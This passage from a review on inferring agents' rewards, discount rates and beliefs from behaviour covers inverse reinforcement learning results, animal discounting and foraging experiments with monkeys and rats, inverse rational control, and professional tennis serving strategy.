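where V is the agent's value function. The agent's choices depend on r(s) + γV(s) for the states it might reach next, and r′(s) + γ′V(s) is the same number. If γ′ is too low, the false reward includes the future value that the analyst has left out, as the short-sighted Zurcher's running costs do.

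A second agent with different patience has a different value function, so it needs a different correction, but the same reward has to fit both agents. In Yao and colleagues' equations, each extra agent adds one equation for every action in every state but only one unknown per state, that agent's value there. With enough agents, the equations should have no solution for most wrong sets of discount factors.

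The team tested this in three small simulated worlds. In the first, agents chose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. In the second, they risked falling off a cliff for a large reward. In the third, which the team called the toy domain, they had to weigh the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. The team observed three agents in each world and tried every combination of discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Only the true combination could reproduce the agents' policies.

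With only two agents in the toy domain, every pair of discount factors could reproduce both policies. Exactly one reward fitted each pair, apart from an added constant, so an analyst who assumed the wrong pair would see a perfect fit and no sign of ambiguity. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks, with errors above 0.5 on the team's measure. Rawat and Rust summarise the study as showing that both rewards and discount factors can be identified from experts with different horizons, but the two-agent result shows that this depends on the number of experts.

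These tests used exact policies, but an analyst with real records has to estimate them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their softmax algorithm accepts more discount factors than the theory allows, because it requires only an approximate match. A shared reward is also a strong assumption. If two superintendents had different running costs, an analyst who assumed the costs were the same could mistake this for a difference in patience. Even among Zurcher's own buses, Rust estimated that running costs rose by $3.75 per band for the newest buses and $1.70 for the older ones.

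### Discounting at a rate that changes

A single discount factor can't describe someone like Alice, who kept putting off her tedious paper until the last possible day. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) allow the weight on a reward to depend on its delay in any way. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. A fixed planning horizon also fits, since it gives full weight to rewards within the horizon and none to later ones.

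Exponential discounting, with a constant γ, is the only kind that never leads an agent to change its mind just because time has passed. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k at 1, the weights on successive steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, a woman values the plan to join and exercise at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

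An analyst therefore has to decide how such a person makes choices. She might stick to her original plan, or follow whatever looks best at each moment. Or she might foresee that she won't go to the gym, and so not buy the membership. Skalse and Abate define three behavioural models for agents like this and prove that, in general, behaviour doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy. More data can't solve this, because the proof assumes the analyst knows the agent's policy exactly. Most of their results apply to tasks that always end within a limited number of steps, since hyperbolically discounted rewards can otherwise add up to infinity.

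The gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman does whatever looks best at each moment, with softmax noise of scale 1. She buys the membership 73 per cent of the time, and once she has it, she exercises 27 per cent of the time. Now suppose her reward is 1 for buying, 0 for exercising and −2 for what follows. Before buying, her best plan is to get the membership and go home, which is worth 1. Once she has it, exercising is worth 0 − 1 = −1. The values she compares are the same as before, so she buys and exercises at the same rates.

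Her best plan at the outset is to buy the membership and use it under the first reward, or to buy it and never go under the second. A friend who wanted to help her carry out her best plan would need to know which reward she has, but couldn't learn this by watching her in this setting, even if the friend knew exactly how she discounts.

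## Animals waiting for food: impatience or misreading of the task

Psychologists usually measure how steeply an animal discounts the future by repeatedly offering it a choice between a small reward soon and a large one later. An animal that picks the small reward could start its next trial sooner, and so might collect more overall. To remove this advantage, experimenters add a pause after each reward, longer after the early one, so that every trial lasts equally long.

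Suppose a monkey can have 2 drops of juice after 2 seconds or 4 drops after 6, and a pause after the juice brings every trial to 10 seconds. If the monkey counts the pause, the early option gives 0.2 drops per second and the late option gives 0.4, so the late option is better. If it ignores the pause, the rates are 1 and 0.67, and the early option looks better. A monkey that picks the early option may be impatient, or it may want as much juice as possible and not realise that a pause follows. Its choice shows impatience only if we assume that it understands the pause.

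### How a pause turns into a discount rate

Researchers usually fit these choices with a hyperbolic formula, in which a reward r delayed by D seconds is worth r/(1 + kD). The monkey in the example will pick the early option if k is above 0.5 per second, which means juice loses half its value in less than 2 seconds.

Now take a monkey that doesn't discount at all. It maximises its rate of intake, but believes that the same pause of c seconds follows every reward. It ranks the options by

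r / (D + c) = (1/c) × r / (1 + D/c)

This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/c, multiplied by a factor of 1/c that is the same for both options and that an analyst would absorb into the noise scale. A monkey that believes the pause is 1 second therefore makes the same choices as one that understands the task and discounts at 1 per second. In the juice example, the monkey picks the early option whenever it believes the pause is shorter than 2 seconds. The real pauses are 8 seconds after the early reward and 4 seconds after the late one.

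A monkey could also notice that the pauses differ but count only part of each. In this example, it would still pick the late option if it counted more than a sixth of each pause, so only a severe misreading would change its choice. When the two options are closer in value, a smaller error is enough.

### Monkeys that can see the pause

Laboratory discount rates are hard to reconcile with how animals behave elsewhere. Rats and pigeons often choose as if food loses half its value in a few seconds. *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys* (2010) points out that animals also store food, stalk prey and travel a long way to good feeding sites. The study varied the information available to two rhesus monkeys about the pause while keeping the reward options the same.

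Each monkey chose between two bars on a screen by looking at one of them. A coloured stripe across each bar showed how much juice it would bring, and the length above the stripe showed how long the monkey would wait for it. The chosen bar then shrank from the top, and the juice came when the top reached the stripe. In the standard version, the screen went blank for a pause after the juice. In the other version, the part of the bar below the stripe showed the length of the pause and kept shrinking until the pause ended.

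With the blank screen, the monkeys' discount rates were 0.48 and 0.22 per second, which gives half-lives of about two and five seconds. When the screen showed the pause, the rate fell to 0.11, and to 0.04 in a version where the monkey also had to keep looking at the bar, giving half-lives of around 10 to 20 seconds. An analyst who used only the standard blank-screen version would have judged the monkeys to be several times more impatient. If the monkeys were making a mistake, they had little reason to correct it, since they earned 89 and 92 per cent of the available juice without seeing the pause.

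The order of the sessions complicates this result. At first the experimenters alternated blocks of about 200 trials with and without the bar that showed the pause, and the monkeys discounted equally steeply in both. Discounting dropped only when every block included the bar, and it rose again when none did. If the monkeys had only lacked the information in the bar, it should have reduced their discounting from the start. They could read the bar, since in control tests they could tell apart bars that differed by half a second. The study suggests that both the mixture of options within a session and learning across sessions mattered.

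Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, varied the pause. In their standard task, the wait and the pause always added up to 6 seconds, and the pause averaged 3. In another version, the pause was fixed at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 seconds, whichever option the monkey chose. They then fitted a model of a monkey that maximises its long-run intake, with a free parameter for the monkey's estimate of the pause. As *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* recounts, this estimate was shorter than the true pause in the standard task and across the range of fixed pauses.

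How steeply the monkeys appeared to discount clearly depended on the length of the fixed pause. That counts against the simplest discounter, which values only the next reward and so should ignore any pause after it, but not against a discounter that also values the rewards of later trials. In the juice example with a fixed pause, a monkey that maximises intake and judges time correctly should switch to the late option once the pause exceeds 2 seconds. A monkey would switch at 5 seconds if it counted only 40 per cent of the pause, or if it understood the pause perfectly, counted every future reward and discounted by a tenth for each second of delay.

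Making the pause more noticeable better distinguishes a monkey that understands the task but discounts later rewards from one that overlooks the pause. Blanchard and colleagues also gave a small reward at the end of the pause, and this reduced discounting, as Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) recount in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*. When all trials last equally long, the extra reward arrives at the same time whichever option the monkey picks. It therefore gives a discounter who understands the task no reason to choose differently, but it could help a monkey that had overlooked the pause.

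*Rationalizing Decision-Making* gives two reasons to doubt that misjudged time explains the whole discrepancy. Animals time intervals from milliseconds to minutes more accurately than this explanation allows, and earlier experiments on the gap between trials found a less clear effect on discounting. But an animal can be good at timing and still pay little attention to one interval. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes that animals track time more precisely when they have more control over the outcome. Its model, in which they have more control before the reward than after it, reproduces the underestimate.

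The review *Time discounting and time preference in animals* finds very little evidence that a preference for the sooner reward shows impulsiveness. Animals may discount weakly, or not at all, and fail to take full account of the pause after the reward. If so, the usual task greatly overestimates how much they discount.

### When to leave a patch

Foraging offers another way to measure patience. An animal at a patch of food that is running out has to decide when to leave for a fresh one. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which addresses this decision. As *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* states it, an animal that maximises its long-run intake should leave when the rate of reward in the patch falls to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time.

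Kane and colleagues used a patch of this kind with rats. The first lever press brought 90 microlitres of sugar water, and each further press brought 8 microlitres less than the one before. Each harvest took 10 seconds in all. To move to a fresh patch, which also took 10 seconds, the rat poked its nose into a hole at the back of the chamber. If we ignore drinking time, n harvests bring 94n − 4n² microlitres in 10n + 10 seconds. Three harvests per patch give 6.15 microlitres per second, four give 6.24 and five give 6.17. The best plan is to leave after four, because a fifth would bring only 58 microlitres in 10 seconds, or 5.8 per second.

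Animals of many species, people included, stay longer than this. The error doesn't cost much. A rat that always takes six harvests still gets 6.0 microlitres per second, and one that takes eight gets 5.5. But ecologists have found overstaying so often that they want an explanation, and several different rats would all leave this patch after exactly six harvests:

- a rat that counts only a third of the time that a harvest takes
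- a rat that understands the task but discounts by 5 per cent per second
- a rat that dislikes leaving as much as it would dislike losing 100 microlitres
- a rat that thinks the habitat pays only 4.5 microlitres per second on average

The first and last of these rats have mistaken beliefs, and the third has an extra want. The second seems impatient, but a rat that doesn't discount would behave the same way if it expected any future reward to disappear with a probability of 5 per cent per second.

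The animals may also want things that the experimenter didn't think to include in the reward. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats*, which also found overstaying, suggests that rats optimise more than food and may weigh it against predators, other rats, effort and the chance to learn about their surroundings. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* adds that food elsewhere may be worth less to an animal that isn't sure of finding it. An analyst who assumes that the reward depends only on food will interpret the effects of all these factors as impatience or error.

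### Five changes to the rats' task

Kane and colleagues changed the task in five ways to decide between the explanations. Eight rats took part in the first four experiments and another eight in the fifth. The rats trained on each condition for five days before five days of testing, so they had time to learn how rewarding the patches were.

In two of the experiments, the rats responded in the direction the theorem predicts. They stayed about 1.9 harvests longer when travel took 30 seconds instead of 10, and left about 2.6 harvests earlier when the patch ran down twice as fast. They also overstayed, by about 3.4 harvests in the first experiment and 2.0 in the second. Each of the imaginary rats above would do much the same, so these results don't show which one the real rats resemble.

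The other three experiments were meant to distinguish between four explanations. Here are the predictions that Kane and colleagues drew from each, with what the rats did. "Diminishing returns" means that a large drink is less than twice as good as one half its size.

| Change to the task | Cost of leaving | Diminishing returns | Misjudged time | Discounting | The rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards and times doubled | Same overstaying | More overstaying | More overstaying | More overstaying | Overstayed by 1.9 more harvests |
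| Three seconds of the wait moved to before the reward | No change | No change | Leave earlier | Leave earlier | Left 2.3 harvests earlier |
| Pause after the reward lengthened from 3 to 12 seconds | Same overstaying | Same overstaying | More overstaying | More overstaying | No significant change in overstaying |

The second experiment in the table provides the clearest evidence. Each harvest took 15 seconds whether the rat waited before or after drinking, so the intake rate was the same in both conditions. A rat that dislikes leaving, or gets less from each extra sip, has no reason to care about the order. The rats did care, so neither explanation can fully account for their behaviour.

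Misjudged time and discounting are harder to separate, because the table gives the same predictions for both. But those predictions depend on the details of each explanation, and working through them helps a little. If everything is doubled, as in Kane and colleagues' experiment, the imaginary rat that counts a third of each harvest would still leave after six, because the ratio of harvesting time to travelling time hasn't changed. It would stay longer only if it shortened long pauses more than brief ones. The rat that discounts by 5 per cent per second would stay for eight harvests instead of six, which is close to the increase Kane and colleagues found.

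A constant discount rate does not explain the results of the next experiment, however. Adding a 3-second wait before every drink delays each future reward by 3 seconds, in this patch and in all later ones. With a constant discount rate, this multiplies the value of staying and the value of leaving by the same number, so the rat should leave when it did before, apart from the effect of noise. A hyperbolic discounter discounts most steeply over short delays, so the immediate drink loses more of its value than the distant ones do, and the rat leaves earlier. A rat that counts the wait before a drink but undercounts the pause after it would also leave earlier, because each harvest now seems to take longer.

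The last experiment directly tested whether rats neglect the pause. The rats left 1.4 harvests earlier when the pause was longer, as the marginal value theorem predicts, so they hadn't ignored it. Kane and colleagues argued that rats which underestimated the pause would have overstayed by more in the long condition. The difference was only 0.34 harvests and not statistically significant, which they took as evidence against neglect of the pause. But according to their own table, discounting also predicts more overstaying here, so the result counts equally against both explanations, and with eight rats it isn't strong evidence against either.

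### Choosing by fit

Kane and colleagues therefore relied on how well different models fitted the rats' choices. The winner was quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after t seconds is worth

[ω exp(−βt) + (1 − ω) exp(−δt)] × r

Here β and δ are the discount rates of a fast and a slow process, and ω is the weight on the fast one. After a penalty for its extra parameters, the model ranked first across the foraging experiments, and the next two models also had hyperbolic preferences. But the team found that all the models of discounting and misjudged time reproduced the general pattern of the foraging results, so the ranking depends on finer differences. It also depends on the formulas they tried for misjudged time, two of which shrank the pause after the reward and one of which stretched the wait before it.

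The rats from the pause experiment then did the standard choice task. They chose between 40 microlitres after 1 second and 40, 80 or 120 microlitres after 1, 2, 4 or 6 seconds. In one version the pause was constant, so a longer wait reduced the rate of intake. In the other, a shorter pause made up for a longer wait. A rat that maximised its intake and understood the pause would ignore the wait in the second version, while a rat that ignored the pause would treat the two versions alike.

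The rats' behaviour fell between these two extremes. Each extra second of waiting lowered the log odds of choosing the later reward by 0.24 in the first version and by 0.15 in the second. Kane and colleagues concluded that the rats had taken the pause into account and preferred early rewards anyway. However, a rat that counted only part of the pause would also fall between the extremes. The rats had only three sessions to learn this task before testing, and the delay and size of the later reward changed every 20 trials. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting again fitted best.

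A referee for *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* raised Blanchard and colleagues' account, in which animals fail to learn the pauses. The referee also pointed to a 2017 paper by Seinstra, Sellitto and Kalenscher, who explained people's behaviour in both kinds of task by rate maximisation. Kane and colleagues discuss this rival explanation in the published paper and allow that costs of leaving, diminishing returns and misjudged time may each contribute.

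### Does patience carry over?

If a discount rate measures a lasting trait of an animal, it should predict what the animal does in another task. Blanchard and Hayden (2015) tested this in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, with four rhesus monkeys that switched between a choice task and a foraging task within a session. The choice task gave discount rates of 0.38 to 0.77 per second. By the formula above, a monkey that maximised its intake would produce the same rates if it believed that a pause of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds followed every reward.

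In the patch task, a monkey that stayed got juice after 0.6 seconds. The first reward was 333 microlitres, and each later one was about 22 microlitres smaller. Leaving took 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds. If the monkeys were as impatient as they appeared in the choice task, they should have stayed far too long. All four left much earlier, and the marginal value theorem, which has no parameters to fit, predicted their departures better than the impatience estimate did. After Blanchard and Hayden excluded some unusually early departures, three monkeys overstayed slightly and the fourth didn't differ reliably from the optimum.

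A monkey's discount rate on a given day also did not predict how long it stayed in patches that day. The correlations for the four monkeys were −0.22, 0.23, −0.30 and 0.24, and none was significant. Blanchard and Hayden concluded that the animals find the structure of the choice task hard to understand. The patch task had no adjustable pause after the reward, only a constant one-second gap between trials, so a monkey that neglected pauses would have misjudged that task less.

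Kane and colleagues suspected that the models were at fault. Earlier studies had used discounting curves with a single parameter and had usually assumed that an animal in the choice task considers only the next reward. When Kane and colleagues modelled rats as counting all future rewards, the fit improved for every type of discounting and the estimated discount rates fell. The assumed planning horizon therefore also affects how impatient an animal looks, even when the analyst gets the pause right.

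However, the longer horizon didn't make the rats' patience consistent between tasks. For six of the eight rats, parameters from the model with a horizon of only one reward predicted foraging better. The rats' choices between early and late rewards also predicted less overstaying than Kane and colleagues observed, an error in the opposite direction from the monkeys'.

For all eight rats, a discounting curve fitted to choices between early and late rewards predicted foraging worse than a curve fitted to foraging. But for three of them, the curve fitted to foraging predicted new choices better than the curve fitted to choices. This is some evidence that behaviour in the two tasks has a common cause, but that cause needn't be a taste for early rewards. Kane and colleagues mention theoretical work in which hyperbolic preferences arise because an animal's forecasts become less reliable the further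 ahead it looks.

### People who don't yet know the habitat

The marginal value theorem assumes that the forager knows the habitat's average rate of reward. The last of the four imaginary rats overstays because it puts this rate at 4.5 microlitres per second instead of 6.24. It takes a sixth harvest because 50 microlitres in 10 seconds, or 5 per second, is more than it expects elsewhere. If that belief is the only problem, the rat should leave earlier as it learns that other patches are better than it thought.

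Harhen and Bornstein proposed in 2023 that people overstay because they are still learning the structure of an unfamiliar environment, such as how many kinds of patch it has and whether the current one is typical. On their account, people also discount future rewards more heavily when they are less sure of that structure. An analyst who assumed that these people already knew the environment would infer a high discount rate and mistake it for a fixed preference. If the account is right, the rate should fall as people learn the environment.

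The obvious test is to let people practise. In *BitterBuster*, people foraged in the neighbourhoods of a virtual world, and their average effective reward rate rose from 0.078 in the first round to 0.117 in the third. The rate at which they left also became more strongly linked to the rewards they collected, a sign, according to the study, that they were learning how well each patch paid. These results support the assumption that newcomers have something to learn, but they don't show that ignorance caused overstaying, since people in this task lost rewards by leaving too early as well as by staying too long.

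*Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* found overstaying in people but not in gerbils. Neither the participants' answers afterwards nor their performance in training suggested that those who overstayed had misunderstood the task. The experimenters had also told everyone in advance that trying to find every reward in a display would lower their overall performance. A simple misreading of the rules is therefore unlikely. Harhen and Bornstein's explanation could still hold, because the warning didn't include how rewarding the next display would be, and people could learn that only by leaving.

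## Steering monkeys and tennis servers: unusual wants or mistaken beliefs

An analyst who assumes rational expectations can't discover that a forager is mistaken about other patches, because the assumption rules out such mistakes. Inverse rational control drops the assumption and estimates an agent's reward and its beliefs about the world together. A study of professional tennis players also drops it, but takes the reward from the rules of the game and estimates only the beliefs.

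### Two boxes of food

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and vanishes at random in each box, and the animal can't see inside. Each box shows one of five colours, and redder colours are more common when it holds food. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. It gets a reward of 1 for food and 0.2 for resting, and loses 0.3 for each press and 0.2 for each of the two steps between the boxes.

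The animal can't choose according to whether a box is full, because it doesn't know. It has to choose according to its belief, the probability it assigns to the box being full. When it opens a box it eats whatever is there, so its belief for that box drops to zero. One step later, a belief of b becomes

b′ = (1 − δ)b + α(1 − b)

where α is the probability that food appears in an empty box in one step, and δ is the probability that it vanishes from a full one. The colour then moves the belief again by Bayes' rule. The animal multiplies the odds that the box is full by how much more often a full box shows that colour than an empty one does.

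Wu and colleagues gave their animal false beliefs about the task. In the first box, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.05, but the animal believes they are 0.2 and 0.1. It also believes the colours are more informative than they are. The colours follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin. If the animal empties the first box and sees the reddest colour one step later, it puts the chance of food at 60 per cent, whereas the correct values give 47 per cent.

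The animal then plans in the usual way, except that its states include beliefs as well as places. The value of pressing the button is the food it expects now, minus the penalty for pressing, plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The animal chooses its actions by softmax, with a little noise.

### Working backwards from the presses

The analyst sees the colours, the walks, the presses and the food, but not the beliefs. For any guess at the animal's numbers and costs, she can work out what it would have believed at each moment, given the colours it had seen, and how probable each of its choices would then have been. She multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole record. Her estimates are the numbers and costs that make this likelihood highest.

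Wu and colleagues rounded beliefs to a grid and let them drift at random between neighbouring values, so even with a definite guess at the model's parameters, the analyst has only a probability for each possible belief. Their method alternates between using the current guess to estimate the beliefs and adjusting the guess to make those beliefs and the observed actions more probable. Repeating these steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation, never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

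With 5,000 steps of behaviour, the method approximately recovered the simulated animal's assumptions and costs, with errors that offset each other. The estimated animal expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original did, which should have made it press more, but its higher cost of pressing made it press less. When Wu and colleagues simulated a new animal with the estimated values, it chose each action about as often as the original and waited about as long between presses.

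They attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. That is reasonable in a simulation where every other assumption is true. But the pattern of errors shows which mistakes are hardest to detect from behaviour. An analyst can be wrong about both what the animal believes and what it dislikes, and still predict its behaviour well.

### One cost for every press

The method can separate beliefs from costs only because it holds other things fixed, especially the form of the costs. When the animal sees the reddest colour, it puts the chance of food at 60 per cent, so a press that costs 0.30 has an expected immediate net reward of 0.30. An analyst who assumed rational expectations would put the chance at 47 per cent and would need a cost of only 0.17 to explain the same eagerness to press.

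Leaving the colours aside, the animal's belief settles at 67 per cent long after its last press, which is now too pessimistic, since the true figure is 75 per cent. The same analyst would have to raise the cost of a press to 0.38. If she has assumed that this cost is constant, she can't match both situations, so her model fits worse than one in which the animal has mistaken beliefs.

If she lets the cost of a press depend on the colour and on the time since the last press, an animal with correct beliefs can behave exactly like the mistaken one. This follows from the identity that recovers a reward from any softmax policy, with the animal's whole history in place of its location. Such costs are not absurd, since an animal might like pressing a button when it sees red.

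Wu and colleagues also assume that the animal knows the task's structure and is wrong only about the values of the task's parameters. They assume it plans optimally given the values it believes, apart from softmax noise. If a real animal had the right values but planned badly, an analyst using the method would conclude that it planned well with the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an analyst could also look for deeper errors, such as a superstition that the two boxes fill together, but only by including a model with that superstition in the comparison.

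The unit of reward is also fixed: food counts as 1, and every cost is a fraction of that. Wu and colleagues don't try to estimate the discount factor. The analyst must also see the same evidence as the animal, which Wu and colleagues point out means treating the colours as the main source of uncertainty and ignoring any noise in the animal's senses.

### Steering to a target that has gone

A related task makes that last assumption hard to keep. A monkey uses a joystick to steer across a virtual plain towards a target that it sees only briefly. The monkey can judge its speed from the moving texture of the ground, but nothing shows its position, so it has to keep a running estimate of how far it has travelled. Some of the error in that estimate comes from the monkey's perception, which the experimenter can't record.

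In 2020 Minhae Kwon and colleagues extended inverse rational control to this kind of steering, with continuous movement and with sensory noise that only the agent experiences. Solving the planning problem again for every guess at the agent's beliefs and costs would take too long, so they trained a neural network to act well across the whole family of possible agents, then searched the family for the member that best explained the steering. They tested this on simulated agents, as did Wu and colleagues in their own follow-up that year, which returned to the foraging task and added simulated neural activity. These tests show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but not whether they are true of monkeys.

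If a monkey stops a metre short of a target 4 metres away, it may think it has arrived because it overestimates its speed by a third. Or it may know where it is and not consider the last metre worth the effort. Testing it with a target 8 metres away can separate these explanations only if the analyst already knows how the belief and the want each change with distance. A monkey that still overestimates its speed by a third will stop 2 metres short, and one that still skips only the last metre will stop 1 metre short. But a monkey that grows tired as it travels might also give up 2 metres short, though it knows where it is.

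### A reward from the rulebook

In tennis, the analyst seems not to need to infer what the server wants, because the rules specify what counts as success. To win a service game, the server needs at least four points and two more than the opponent. On each point he can aim at the receiver's left, right or body, and he gets a second serve if the first one misses. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, give the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust cite this as a case where an analyst can infer what people believe by using a known reward and restricting the form of the beliefs.

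Game theory predicts that, in equilibrium, such a server has the same chance of winning the point with every direction he uses. If serves to the left won more often, he should serve left more often, and the receiver would then start to guard the left until it no longer had any advantage. Earlier studies found that professionals come close to this pattern. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) used nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates fitted the theory very closely.

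Anderson and colleagues looked at individual pairs of players instead. They downloaded 3,587 matches from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record matches shot by shot, and concentrated on six former world number ones playing each other on hard courts. This gave ten combinations of server and receiver. For each combination, they estimated the chance that a serve lands in and the chance that the server wins the rally if it does. They let both chances depend on the serve's direction, the side of the court, whether it was a first or second serve, and whether the server was repeating the direction of his previous first serve to that side, an effect the researchers call muscle memory.

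With these estimates, Bellman's equation gives the best direction to serve at every score. Small advantages add up over the many points in a game. Increasing a server's share of points won from 50 to 55 per cent increases their share of games won from 50 to 62 per cent.

### How far from the best serve?

For nine of the ten combinations, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that every direction gave the same chance of winning the point. In all ten, the best strategy raised the estimated chance of winning the game by 6 to 20 percentage points. The table below shows five of the combinations. Its last two columns give the chance of winning implied by the beliefs Anderson and colleagues inferred under two assumptions about how far ahead the server plans.

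| Server and receiver | Present serves | Best serves | Inferred beliefs, planning the whole game | Inferred beliefs, planning one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 65% | 71% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% | 58% | 72% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 94% | 80% | 85% |
| Nadal to Federer | 81% | 88% | 64% | 81% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 88% | 76% | 82% |

Anderson and colleagues inferred the server's beliefs by looking for probabilities that would make his actual choices the best ones, apart from some softmax noise. The result depends on how far ahead he is assumed to plan. If Nadal plans over the whole game against Federer, his serves imply that he expects to win only 64 per cent of his service games, though he actually wins about 80 per cent. If he plans only to the end of the current point, his inferred beliefs predict about the right number of wins,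 and the remaining errors are about which serve direction works best.

Anderson and colleagues usually rejected the version in which the server plans the whole game. Planning one point at a time fitted best for four of the ten combinations, planning only the current serve for three, and planning the whole game for one. A purely descriptive model fitted the other two best. Short-sightedness barely hurts these players, because a server with accurate beliefs who planned one point at a time would get nearly all of the available gain. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the players optimise well enough but are mistaken about their own or their opponent's strengths and weaknesses.

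Even when the reward is fixed, a server's choices don't determine his beliefs. A server who divides his first serves evenly between left and right may think that each wins 60 per cent of points, or that each wins 70 per cent. Anderson and colleagues describe each server's choices with 12 numbers but have 33 to estimate, 32 for his beliefs and one for the noise. To compensate, they require the same probabilities to explain both where the server aims and what happens to his serves. This pulls the inferred beliefs towards the true probabilities, so the study partly assumes a mild form of the rational expectations it set out to test.

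### Are the gains real?

Some of the gains look too large. If points are independent, Nadal would have to raise the share of service points he wins against Djokovic from 59 per cent to 71 per cent to win 92 per cent of his service games. That seems hard to achieve just by aiming the same serves differently.

Chance may account for part of the reported gain. If a server wins 65 per cent of points whichever way he serves, an analyst with 100 serves in each of three directions will still find some differences by luck, and the direction that looks best will on average show a win rate of about 69 per cent. Always choosing that direction would appear to raise the server's chance of winning a game from 83 to 89 per cent, although the true gain is zero. This apparent gain is about as large as the one reported for Federer against Djokovic.

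Anderson and colleagues were aware of this danger. They drew 500 alternative sets of probabilities, scattered around their estimates, and found that the recommended strategy still beat the players' own. But the alternatives centre on the same estimates used to work out the strategy, so a serve direction that did better by chance in the data keeps that advantage, on average, in the simulations. A better check would be to work out the strategy from half of the matches and test it on the other half.

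The muscle-memory assumption also matters. Without it, the test of equal chances on each point rejects equality for only two combinations instead of nine. Servers' choices clearly depend on where they served before, but for eight of the ten combinations the results of their serves showed no statistically significant dependence. Anderson and colleagues suggest that receivers adjust their position and cancel the effect. If so, servers have less to exploit, and the results are closer to those of Gauriot and colleagues than they seem, because the clearest departures from equal win rates appear only when the analysis accounts for earlier serves.

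Players also know things that the records leave out, such as the state of a sore shoulder. Suppose a server wins 70 per cent of points to the left on good days and 55 per cent on bad days, and always wins 63 per cent to the right. He serves left on good days and right on bad days, which are equally common, and wins 66.5 per cent overall. The records show him winning 70 per cent to the left and 63 per cent to the right, so an analyst would advise him to serve left every time. That would lower his overall rate to 62.5 per cent.

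A referee raised the problem of private information. Anderson and colleagues replied that their strategies improve the chance of winning on average, even if a player sometimes knows better. That reply fails for the server with the sore shoulder, because his reasons for choosing a direction also affect how well it works. Anderson and colleagues also found that serve results were stable across periods and between early and late sets. This makes long-lasting injuries a less likely explanation, but these comparisons wouldn't detect good and bad days spread evenly over a career.

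### Enough serves to learn from

Rational expectations appeals to analysts because it lets them replace the agent's beliefs, which they can't observe, with frequencies they can count. The assumption is most plausible when the agent has had many chances to learn, gets clear feedback and has a lot to gain. It is less plausible for an animal that must discover the pause after its food, because the pause may pass without any signal.

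Tennis professionals have strong incentives and see the result of every serve within seconds, but they can still need many serves to learn which direction wins more points. Suppose that serves to the left win 68 per cent of points against a particular opponent and serves to the right win 64 per cent. A player would need about 1,100 serves in each direction to distinguish these rates with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors). Anderson and colleagues had 1,405 first and second serves by Nadal to Djokovic on hard courts, spread over several years and three directions.

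Even a careful player who learned only by counting results could therefore stay wrong by a few percentage points for most of a career. Anderson and colleagues don't explain why players with so much at stake have mistaken beliefs, although they take the growth of tennis analytics as a sign that players have something to learn. Scarce data would be a simple explanation, but it would also make the researchers' own estimates uncertain, since those estimates come from much the same serves.

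### If winning isn't everything

Anderson and colleagues can attribute every departure from the best strategy to beliefs because they have ruled out other wants. Suppose a player has a 68 per cent chance of winning the point when he serves left and 64 per cent when he serves right, but he uses both equally. If he cares only about winning, he must underrate the left or overrate the right, by a combined 4 percentage points. If his beliefs are accurate, serving right must give him some other benefit worth 4 per cent of a point. Perhaps it strains his shoulder less or takes less effort, or he enjoys the variety. His choice depends only on the sum of his believed chance of winning and any other benefit of the serve, so we can't tell from it whether he has a mistaken belief or another want.

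An unusual want is a less plausible explanation the more a server gives up for it. If Nadal could really win 20 more service games in every 100 against Djokovic, he would be giving up about one a set for comfort or variety, which few people would believe. A want worth 4 per cent of a point is much more plausible, and it would be enough to explain why a server passed up a gain the size of Federer's against Djokovic.

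The two explanations also lead to different predictions at different scores. For a server who wins 60 per cent of points, the next point changes his chance of winning the game by 69 percentage points at 30–40, but by only 5 at 40–0. If serving left adds 4 percentage points to his chance of winning the point, it adds nearly 3 to his chance of winning the game at 30–40, but only 0.2 at 40–0. A server who is sparing his shoulder should therefore accept the strain of serving left at 30–40 and avoid it at 40–0, whereas one who is mistaken about how well serving left works should make the same mistake at both scores.

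Anderson and colleagues' preferred model can't show this pattern because it lets a player's serves depend on the side of the court but not on the score. They report that a version that also accounted for how far ahead the server was led to the same general conclusions.

A player who wants only to win still has reasons to look beyond the current game. He may save energy for a later set, or vary his serve so that the receiver doesn't learn what to expect. The rules reward him for winning the match, but Anderson and colleagues apply that reward to each service game separately. The best strategies in the study are predictable, and their calculated gains assume that the receiver keeps playing as before, so Anderson and colleagues advise players against adopting them. They also calculated less predictable strategies, which beat the players' own by a smaller margin.

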